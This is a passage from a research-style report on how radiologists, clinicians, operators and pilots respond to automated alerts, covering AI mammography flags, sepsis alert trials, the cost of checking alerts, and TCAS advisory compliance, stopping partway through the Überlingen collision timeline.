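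Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, or 48%. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9 in every 100 alerts shown were therefore correct, compared with 1 cancer found per 100 AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD. One likely reason is that Vara's safety net had a stricter threshold, flagging about 1.5% of examinations, while Lunit's detector flagged about 5.5%. The radiologists who accepted half of Vara's alerts may therefore not regard AI very differently from the panel that recalled 5% of the women flagged by Lunit's detector.

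Eisemann and colleagues give no cancer count for the 1,156 alerts that radiologists did not accept. They say that these rejections may have spared women needless recalls or missed chances to find cancer, and they plan to investigate with two to three years of follow-up. Radiologists probably gave the alerts some thought, because examinations that set off the safety net took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 for those on which the AI gave no verdict. But that median may include examinations that the radiologist already considered suspicious. The outcome is also unknown for most of the 536 women whose alerts a radiologist accepted but who were not recalled.

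Norwegian data give a rough idea of how many cancers the rejected alerts might have included. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports results for a similar safety-net score. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 3,795 cancers that screening had found. Of the roughly 6,400 other women in that 1%, 147 (2.3%) developed interval cancers. In the top 2% of examinations, the equivalent rate was 1.7%. At those rates, about 20 to 27 of the 1,156 German women would have developed interval cancers. The true number could be lower because a radiologist had looked again at each of the German women's images, or higher if cancers found in the next screening round are included.

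A trial's overall results cannot fill this gap. The ecancer article *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women screened with AI in MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, and 93 among the 52,872 screened without AI. Those totals are useful for deciding whether to adopt the system, but they don't show separate outcomes for the women whose flags radiologists rejected.

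PRAIM also produced an unplanned example of disuse. Radiologists could read each examination in either the AI software or their usual viewer. Some opened the AI software for examinations it had labelled normal and switched to the usual viewer for the rest. Among the examinations read entirely without the AI software, 3,140 were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, but nobody saw an alert.

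Users gave two practical reasons for what looks like avoiding a detector where it could help most. The usual viewer could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI software could not do until an update during the study. Also, readers' marks displayed properly in the consensus conference only if everyone had used the same software. A survey of trust in AI would not have revealed either problem.

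### Hiding the source of a flag

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, varied whether radiologists knew the source of a flag. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. The first reader was randomly either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and the study also randomized whether the second readers were told which. The boxes looked the same in every case, and the second readers could keep or remove them or add their own.

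Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings, not of the first readers' errors. Over the whole study, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors. The paper's abstract attributes the rise to naming the AI, but its results section refers to naming the first reader, whether AI or human, so it is unclear whether naming a human would have had the same effect.

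The result shows that knowing a flag's source can change what radiologists do, and in this case it improved their decisions. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with the first readers' average of 84.5%. The second readers had received a summary of the AI's performance beforehand, so they had reason to doubt its flags more than a human's, and the result is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

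Sossavi and colleagues also compared AI and human first readers whose opinions were equally right or wrong. The second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, mainly because second readers removed the AI's false boxes. This could reflect suspicion of AI, but the AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

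The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags, and all 13 came from the AI. That is roughly one in twelve of its correct flags. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. The radiologist knew that the flag came from AI in seven of the dismissals and did not know in the other six.

Radiologists dismissed seven correct AI flags when they could see the AI label and six when it was concealed. This split gives no sign that the label was the main cause, but 13 cases are too few to rule that out. Disclosure could have quadrupled such dismissals or cut them by two-thirds and still be compatible with the same split. The label cannot explain the six concealed cases, and radiologists who did not know the source rejected no correct human flags. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were hard to see, that false boxes elsewhere distracted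 the radiologists, or that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the right place.

The experiment involved only four second readers, and more than a third of the women had cancer, so radiologists may have been more alert than in ordinary screening. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. But random assignment makes this the most direct evidence on bias towards the source. It suggests the label made radiologists more careful without making them noticeably more likely to dismiss a correct flag.

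### What radiologists learned from older software

Doubts about flags in mammography predate the current detectors. US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography in 1998. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that over 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography had CAD by 2016, although several studies had found that it did not make diagnoses more accurate.

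Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested whether radiologists recognised the software's correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without the software's help. Of these mammograms, 66 showed a cancer that radiologists had originally missed. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, each radiologist overlooked an average of 13 cancers that the software then marked correctly. After seeing the marks, they recognised an average of 3.75 of these cancers and ignored the other 9.25, or 71%.

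The software produced about 0.6 false marks per image, or 2.4 per four-image examination. If it marks one overlooked cancer for every 1,000 women screened, a radiologist who recognises a third of the correct marks would find one extra cancer in 3,000 examinations, after looking at about 7,200 false marks. Nishikawa and colleagues similarly estimated that a radiologist might need to read several thousand mammograms before finding the software useful. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, but the correct marks were also on cancers that people had already missed once, so some radiologists may have looked carefully and still seen nothing.

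Rejecting nearly all of the marks could still be sensible. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Even so, introducing the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, and the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Detectors now make far fewer false marks. An earlier study in the NHS programme found 1.59 per examination with the older software, while the AI that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 per examination among women without cancer. Radiologists who learned to dismiss the old marks may still be dismissing marks from newer detectors that deserve more attention. That would help explain the Swedish panel's decisions, but none of these studies compared radiologists who had used the older software with those who had not.

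### Doubting flags but trusting silence

Radiologists can also be right to doubt a flag. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced NHS readers as they read 60 mammograms. They read the cases first alone and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's AI, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had falsely marked.

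The false marks did not increase needless recalls. The readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of those 14 women when working alone and 39% when they saw the AI's false marks. In one case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when working alone, but only two did after seeing three false marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have helped by showing the readers that the AI rated the areas as only mildly suspicious.

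Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the readers' scepticism as "reasonably well-calibrated". The result shows that experienced readers can reject false flags, but calibration also depends on what they do with correct ones. A reader who rejected every flag would look perfect on these 14 women. Some of the improvement may even have come from trusting the AI. A reader might have decided against recalling a woman for a suspicious spot because the AI had not marked it.

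The readers relied too much on the AI when it raised no flag. On the 14 cancers it missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used it. They also moved their eyes around these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Readers always used the AI in the second round, so the experiment cannot fully separate its effect from that of seeing the cases again, although familiarity alone should not have made them miss more cancers. A single rating of trust would not have shown that readers seldom followed the AI's false flags but relied on it too much when it raised none.

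The researchers suggest that manufacturers set their thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss the false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict for any given detector, because lowering its threshold also adds marks.

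## How hesitation uses up the time a detector saves

Spending nine extra seconds reading a mammogram does the patient no harm, because her treatment would start days or weeks later anyway. A slow response matters much more when oil is escaping or an infection is spreading. In those cases, an early warning is useful only if the operator acts before the time it saved runs out. An operator can lose most of that time without rejecting any alerts, by hesitating over each one.

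### Five steps from event to response

The time between an event and the response to it has five parts: the detector picks up the event and sends an alert, and the operator notices the alert, cross-checks it against underlying data such as a pressure reading, decides what to do, and acts. In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) modelled alarm response times to study the Ladbroke Grove rail accident in Britain.

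Under-trust mostly adds time between the alert and the response. An operator who expects another false alarm may finish the current job before looking at the new alert, and may then cross-check it, which a fully trusting operator would not do. Deciding also takes longer if the operator waits for a second alert or asks a colleague. The times in this table are invented and are measured from the start of a real event.

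| Step | Alert accepted at once | Alert checked first |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector sends alert** | 3 s | 3 s |
| **Operator notices it** | 2 s | 2 s |
| **Operator checks the data** | – | 30 s |
| **Operator decides** | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Operator acts** | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Total** | 10 s | 40 s |

Suppose that without the detector, the operator would take 70 seconds to find the event and respond. The speed advantage is then 60 seconds, the difference between 70 and 10. The share of it that the operator keeps is:

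share kept = (unaided time − actual time) / (unaided time − time with immediate acceptance)

An operator who checks a correct alert keeps 30 of the 60 seconds the detector can save, or 50%. An operator who rejects it has to find the event unaided, which takes 70 seconds and saves no time. If the operator accepts 50% of correct alerts at once, checks 30% and rejects 20%, the average response takes 31 seconds and keeps 39 of the 60 seconds, or 65%.

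The share of the saved time that an operator keeps can fall below zero if a rejected alert makes the operator slower than no alert would. For example, someone who has just blamed a leak alarm on a vapour bubble may blame the next low pressure reading on the bubble too. At Marshall, Enbridge acted only when an outsider telephoned, so it kept none of the 17 hours the first leak alarm could have saved.

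### Why averages mislead when there is a deadline

Suppose the response in this example is useful only within 30 seconds. Half of the responses are too late, by 10 seconds for checked alerts and 40 for rejected ones. The average is 31 seconds, only one second late, because responses to accepted alerts come 20 seconds early, but that doesn't make the late responses useful.

Three crews could all average 31 seconds, and so keep the same 65% of the speed advantage, with very different results:

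| Crew's responses | In time for a 30-second deadline | In time for a 45-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **All take 31 seconds** | 0% | 100% |
| **50% accepted, 30% checked, 20% rejected** | 50% | 80% |
| **65% accepted, 35% rejected** | 65% | 65% |

The crew that does best with the shorter deadline does worst with the longer one. Comparing crews therefore requires both the number of responses that met the deadline and the average time saved.

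The deadline also affects which improvements are worth making. If engineers made the detector two seconds faster, the average response time would fall, but only half of the responses would arrive within 30 seconds, as before. If they put the pressure readings next to the alert and cut the check from 30 seconds to 15, checked alerts would take 25 seconds and 80% of responses would be in time.

### Response times when many alerts are false

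Real response times can split into fast and slow groups like this. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave participants a continuous tracking task and interrupted it with warnings of varying PPV. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings.

Participants responded quickly when a high share of warnings was correct (a high PPV) and mostly slowly when the share was low. At middle-to-low values, their response times formed a short cluster and a long one, so an average would have described few of the actual responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were correct, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest value tested.

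Getty and colleagues found that participants' strategies were close to optimal for the rewards on offer, since leaving the tracking task for a warning that was probably false cost them money. Their slow responses were therefore not a sign of under-trust. A control room manager who saw the same slow responses might blame the operators' attitude, when the solution would be a detector with a higher PPV or a larger reward for speed.

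One or two false alarms may be enough to make drivers respond more slowly to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* reports an experiment in which drivers moved over sooner when warned that an emergency vehicle was approaching. By the third such event, drivers whose earlier warnings had all been true moved over faster than those who had received a false one. Drivers who had received two false alarms were no slower than those who had received one, which suggests that the first false alarm caused most of the delay.

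In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early sound helped people find a road hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 11 metres in that time. The errors in that experiment were in the timing of the warnings. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings didn't help at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how often hazards occurred, so false alarms may not fully explain the different results.

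### What a check takes from other work

In a simulated chemical plant run by Manzey and colleagues, letting participants check alarms almost removed the cry-wolf effect, but each check took about eight seconds away from their other task. The study's scoring system makes it possible to estimate whether the checks were worthwhile.

In the three groups with PPVs of 10%, 30% and 50%, participants completed about 14 fewer supply orders per 100 containers than people who could not check. At 1.5 points an order, they lost 21 points. The detector's hit and false alarm rates imply that it raised between 42 and 53 alarms per 100 containers in these groups, so participants lost a little under half a point per alarm.

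With two points won or lost on each decision, a check that always gave the right answer beat ignoring the alarm by an average of 0.4 points at a PPV of 10%, 1.2 points at 30% and 2 points at 50%. Checking brought a clear net gain at 30% and 50%, and roughly none at 10%. This estimate is rough, partly because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that what the experimenters call "over-checking" lost participants few points.

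The experiment's design also favored checking. Participants had five seconds to start a check but could then take as long as they needed, so no check came too late. The results therefore measure how much checks take away from other work, but not any harm from a late response.

When the experimenters added a third task, participants became quicker both to act on alarms and to ignore them. At a PPV of 70%, most acted on alarms without checking them. They also trusted the system more when there was no alarm. In the group where 93% of green lights were correct, the share that participants checked fell from about 40% to about 9%. A heavy workload can thus reduce some of the time people lose to doubt, but it does so for wrong alerts as well as correct ones.

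The eight seconds also do not include the time a person needs to resume the interrupted task. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, describes a pilot who confirms that an alert is false and takes no action, but still has to find their place in the earlier task. Across four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory in the tasks that the alerts interrupted. The 2007 experiment by Wickens and Colcombe described earlier found better tracking with more false alarms, so the harm from these interruptions does not always outweigh the benefit of having fewer missed events to watch for.

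### When a check is worth the delay

The earlier rule for ignoring alerts assumed that a check would finish in time to help. If harm grows during the check, the operator has to count that as well. As before, let *p* be the probability that the alert is correct, *F* the loss from responding to a false alert and *C* the cost of the check in lost work. Let *D* be the extra harm done if a real event has to wait until the check is over. Checking beats acting at once when:

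*pD* + *C* < (1 − *p*)*F*

Checking an alert before acting is justified when the average harm from waiting, plus the lost work, is less than the average harm from acting needlessly. The more likely the alert is to be real, the shorter a check has to be to be worthwhile.

If a needless pipeline shutdown costs $60,000 and a real leak does $10,000 of damage a minute, the longest check worth making is 6(1 − *p*)/*p* minutes. The dollar figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out *C* for simplicity.

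| Probability that the alert is correct | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|
| 9% | 61 minutes |
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 40 seconds |

A fixed time limit, such as the ten minutes that Enbridge allowed its operators, suits only one level of confidence in an alert. On these figures, ten minutes would be right for an alert with a 37.5% chance of being correct, and too long for any alert more likely than that. If a missed event would do little harm, the best choice is to ignore the alert rather than check it at length.

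With a hard deadline, harm jumps when the deadline passes instead of growing steadily. In the earlier example, if the alert is real, a checked response that takes 40 seconds misses the 30-second deadline and helps no more than ignoring the alert would, and the operator has also spent 30 seconds checking. A check that cannot finish in time is therefore never the best choice, and the operator should either act without checking or carry on with other work. Where an action is easy to undo, the operator can act first and check afterwards, because a false alert then causes only a short interruption.

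The rule assumes that the check gives the right answer. At Marshall, Enbridge's staff spent hours on the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. If staff sometimes dismiss a real event after checking, then checking leads to part of the loss from ignoring the alert, in addition to the loss from delay.

People do not always base how much they check on what they stand to gain or lose by checking. In the experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, a right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a second look used up two. Whatever the images were supposed to show, a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Yet participants whose cue was prone to false alarms took many more second looks when they believed the task was cancer screening. Their caution did little harm, because nothing got worse while they looked. In an emergency,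 the same habit would lead people to check most when delay does the most damage.

### Checks that hold up the next alert

While an operator checks one alert, the next has to wait, and it may be the real one. The wait gets longer as the operator gets busier. Suppose alerts reach a single operator at random, one a minute on average, and each takes the same time, *s*, to check. If the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, queueing theory gives an average wait of *ρs* / [2(1 − *ρ*)] before the operator reaches an alert.

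| Time spent on each alert | Share of time busy | Average wait | Wait plus handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 17% | 1 s | 11 s |
| 40 s | 67% | 40 s | 80 s |
| 50 s | 83% | 125 s | 175 s |
| 55 s | 92% | 303 s | 358 s |

Spending 30 seconds more on every alert raises the average response time from 11 seconds to 80. The operator in the earlier example needed only 70 seconds to find an event unaided, so checking every alert would more than cancel the detector's speed advantage. Most of the added delay comes from alerts waiting in the queue, which a trial that timed single alerts would not measure.

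The last rows show how sharply the wait grows when the operator has little time to spare. In Xiao's model of online medical consultations, the chance that a patient has to wait also stays fairly low until doctors are busy about 80% of the time, then climbs steeply. With 50 patients an hour and five minutes for each AI-assisted diagnosis, five doctors can keep up, though they are busy 83% of the time. If all five switched to ten-minute independent diagnoses, they would see 30 patients an hour, and the queue would grow by 20 every hour. Keeping up would take nine doctors. Xiao chose these numbers for illustration, but a hospital that plans its staffing as if doctors will accept an AI's advice instantly would face the same problem once they started checking that advice.

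Delay probably does more harm in network defence than it used to. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. If an intruder does damage twice as fast, the longest check worth making is half as long. More frequent attacks also make each alert more likely to be real, which shortens the longest worthwhile check further, and they add alerts to the analysts' queue. The agency also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen, so responding faster to alerts is only part of an effective defence.

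### What happened when hospitals used sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and doctors try to give antibiotics early, so hospitals have good reason to want early alerts and quick responses to them.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, analyses patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. A doctor or nurse then enters an evaluation of the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This is an imperfect measure of the positive predictive value (PPV) because it depends on the judgement of the people whose trust is in question, and any alert they wrongly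 dismissed counted as false.

The main study of TREWS, published in 2022, tested whether patients did better when staff confirmed the alert promptly. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had identified before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than among the remaining patients, a relative reduction of about 19%. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.3).

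These figures are consistent with hesitation causing deaths, but nobody randomly assigned patients to quick or slow confirmation. In a hypothetical example, prompt confirmation has no effect on deaths. Half the patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. The other half are on overstretched wards, where 18% die and staff confirm 40% promptly. Deaths would then be 14% among patients with prompt confirmation and 16.5% among the others, a 2.5-point gap due entirely to the difference between wards.

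Statistical adjustment removes such differences only if the researchers measured what causes them. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the comparison would instead understate the benefit of a prompt response. Late confirmation doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since the doctor may have been with another patient.

Randomised trials avoid this problem for the alert itself, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes two in its review. One followed 598 patients with sepsis in a single emergency department. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days rather than 22.5. The pharmacist's involvement may explain part of the gain, because the message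 gave a second person a reason to act.

The other study, in a Thai hospital, compared 256 patients treated with the help of a machine-learning alert to 318 treated without it. The median time from first assessment to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. But the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, and the share within three hours rose from 89.0% to 94.5%.

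The largest trial, SCREEN, measured deaths among 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five hospitals, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that the hospitals were in Saudi Arabia and that groups of wards switched on the alert one after another in random order, with the wards still without it serving as the comparison. The alert used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff received the alerts.

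SCREEN is much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison that a sepsis alert can save lives, despite any doubts or delays among staff. It does not show how many more patients would have survived if staff had responded faster. Measuring that would take a trial in which all staff received the same alert and a randomly chosen group got extra help to respond quickly.

Of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three looked at patients' treatment or outcomes, while the others tested how well the software predicted sepsis. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour and had a 14% relative reduction in deaths, but the evaluation was not randomised.

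A fast response is of little use if the alert comes late. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial detector, reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts the figure at 63% when the model used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when the data came from before they had ordered a blood culture. If a doctor already suspects sepsis, the alert saves little or no time, so hesitating over it loses little. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Some of the rest may have been correct but added nothing to what staff already knew.

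Designers may also give up some of a detector's lead time to make its alerts more believable. After feedback from staff, the version of TREWS described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* delayed its alert until there was a sign of organ failure. If staff would have dismissed or put off an earlier alert, waiting may have led to earlier treatment.

Another hospital system called the emergency team automatically, so patients did not have to wait for a member of staff to call for help. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of the system by Nahass and colleagues. Fewer patients died after the automatic alerts began, but the team also received more calls, so the benefit may have come partly from visits to patients for whom nobody would otherwise have called.

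## Collision advisories that pilots do not follow

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots who are on course to hit another aircraft and tells them what to do. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Pilots have well under a minute to act, whereas hospital staff may have an hour or more to act on a sepsis alert. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski give an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and note that the reduction depends on how well pilots comply.

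### From a radio reply to a climb

TCAS II, the type that airliners carry, works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at 960 knots will meet in 30 seconds.

If another aircraft looks likely to come too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for it. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. In TCAS II, this is always an instruction about vertical movement, such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off", and never an instruction to turn.

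If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units exchange messages so that they don't send both crews the same way. If one crew hears "climb", the other may hear "descend". TCAS reassesses the threat every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

Pilots have five seconds to start responding to an advisory, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association, IATA, and Europe's air traffic agency, EUROCONTROL. They should then accelerate at 0.25 g until they reach the required vertical speed, normally 1,500 feet a minute for a climb or descent. From level flight this takes about three seconds. At that speed, each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who starts on time gains about 460 feet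 of height, and one who starts ten seconds late gains about 210.

The rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, mainly because the other crew may already be carrying out their half of a coordinated manoeuvre. The controller may not know about either advisory until a pilot reports it, and could send one aircraft in the same direction as the other. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller should stop giving that aircraft instructions. Only other critical warnings, such as those for a stall or nearby ground, take priority over a resolution advisory.

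The stakes also favor following the advisory, because a needless response only changes the aircraft's altitude briefly, while a collision could kill hundreds of people. Pilots also have no time to make a useful check first.

### A year of advisories on radar

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can report it to ground radar stations. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used these reports to study 12 months of traffic over the busy western and central part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess compliance for 1,032 of these, because the radar messages for the other 144 did not include the vertical speed limit that the crew had to observe.

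Two tests measured compliance. The strict test compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the advisory called for. The adjusted test, added after experts commented on the first results, checks whether the aircraft had changed its vertical speed as much as it could have by that moment, given the five-second reaction time and the limit on how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

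| Response | Strict test, 8 s | Strict test, 12 s | Adjusted test, 8 s | Adjusted test, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| **Too weak** | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| **No response** | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| **Opposite** | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| **Excessive** | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The strict test has no separate category for pilots who did nothing, and its 12-second figures cover only advisories still active by then. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) wrote in *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the study's first edition, that almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly at 12 seconds. But weak and opposite responses add up to 34%, and including excessive responses brings the total to 45%.

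The table counts 34% of advisories as flown in the opposite direction, but most of those pilots probably didn't manoeuvre against the advisory. The international federations of pilots and controllers repeated the figure in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, as the share of cases in which pilots "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". Of the 348 opposite responses, 315 were to advisories to level off. These typically arise when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude, 1,000 feet from another aircraft. The controller has separated the two correctly, but TCAS has no information that the first aircraft is about to level off.

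Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds after the advisory, and so will fail the strict test despite responding correctly. The adjusted test counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. By that test, only one of the 759 advisories to level off drew an opposite response.

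On the strict test, allowing 12 seconds instead of eight raised the share of level-off advisories that crews followed from 43% to 63%. For instructions to climb or descend, the share stayed at about a quarter.

Slow reactions explain little of the poor response to those instructions. On the adjusted test, 63 of 270 crews whom TCAS told to climb or descend had not responded after eight seconds. Four seconds later, 22 of those advisories had ended. Of the other 41 crews, 36 still had not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one had begun a weak response. Crews in level flight were the least responsive, and 24 of 38 had not responded after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study pilots' reasons, so these cases could include crews who distrusted the advisory and crews who had good grounds for not following it.

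Radar also times pilots' responses imprecisely. The messages carry no timestamp, and an advisory may have sounded up to about three seconds before radar picked it up, so some crews could have had about 11 seconds to pass the "eight-second" test. But the radar software smooths the altitude data, which can make a response look later or smaller than it was, so the adjusted test allows an error of 300 feet a minute.

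Failing to respond seems to reduce separation. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft came within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically after a single advisory. The average vertical gap was about 460 feet when crews followed an instruction to climb or descend (seven cases) and about 280 feet when they did not respond (26 cases), but these are small samples.

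### What pilots report

In late 2016, EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) surveyed pilots online about the previous five years. The results appear in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Of 3,800 respondents, 1,387 had experienced a resolution advisory, and 1,321 of them answered further questions. Of those, 194 (15%) had experienced at least one advisory that they could not follow or did not follow precisely.

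That 15% is a share of pilots. The share of advisories not followed is lower, because many pilots had received several and followed most of them. The 1,321 pilots reported at least 2,048 advisories, and EUROCONTROL estimated that about 229 of these, or 11%, were not followed. EUROCONTROL's one-page summary, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, mislabels the share of pilots as a share of advisories ("15% of RAs not followed"). Its "6% of opposite responses to RAs" is also mislabeled, since it is 6% of the advisories that were not followed.

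Both 11% and 15% are far below the radar study's 45%. Pilots also described what they did when they did not follow an advisory. If those answers apply to all 229 cases, the survey and the radar study compare as follows:

| Share of all advisories | Survey | Radar, adjusted test, 8 s | Radar, adjusted test, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No manoeuvre** | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| **Too weak** | 4% | 31% | 28% |
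| **Excessive** | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| **Opposite** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Total not flown correctly** | 11% | 45% | 46% |

The two methods give similar figures for how often pilots do nothing or go the wrong way. Most of the gap between them comes from weak responses, and much of the rest comes from excessive ones. A pilot who climbed at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS called for 1,500 may well remember following the advisory, but that response fails the radar test.

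Pilots also probably under-reported unfollowed advisories. Not following one usually breaks the rules, and 55 of the 194 pilots who admitted it would not say how many times it had happened. The samples also differ in altitude. In the survey, 46% of the unfollowed advisories came below 3,000 feet, where pilots can often see the other aircraft or are close to the ground, compared with only about 3% of the advisories in the radar study.

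Earlier estimates of the share of advisories not followed varied even more. EUROCONTROL cites IATA keyword searches of incident databases, which gave 1% in Europe and 4% worldwide, and data from 2011, which gave 35% for flights in European cruise airspace. In the 2011 data, pilots responded to 21% of advisories with the wrong vertical speed, did not react to 11% and flew in the opposite direction on 3%. A TCAS compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how compliance was defined.

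Recorders on the aircraft would give better data than radar or memory. IATA recommends that airlines apply the adjusted test to their recordings, and it planned to add the results to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. Apparently, neither IATA nor EUROCONTROL had published newer compliance rates by early December 2026.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The flight recorders and radio recordings show how the Tupolev's crew came to act against their collision advisory.

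| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **43** | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| **36** | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend |
| **29** | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| **8** | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

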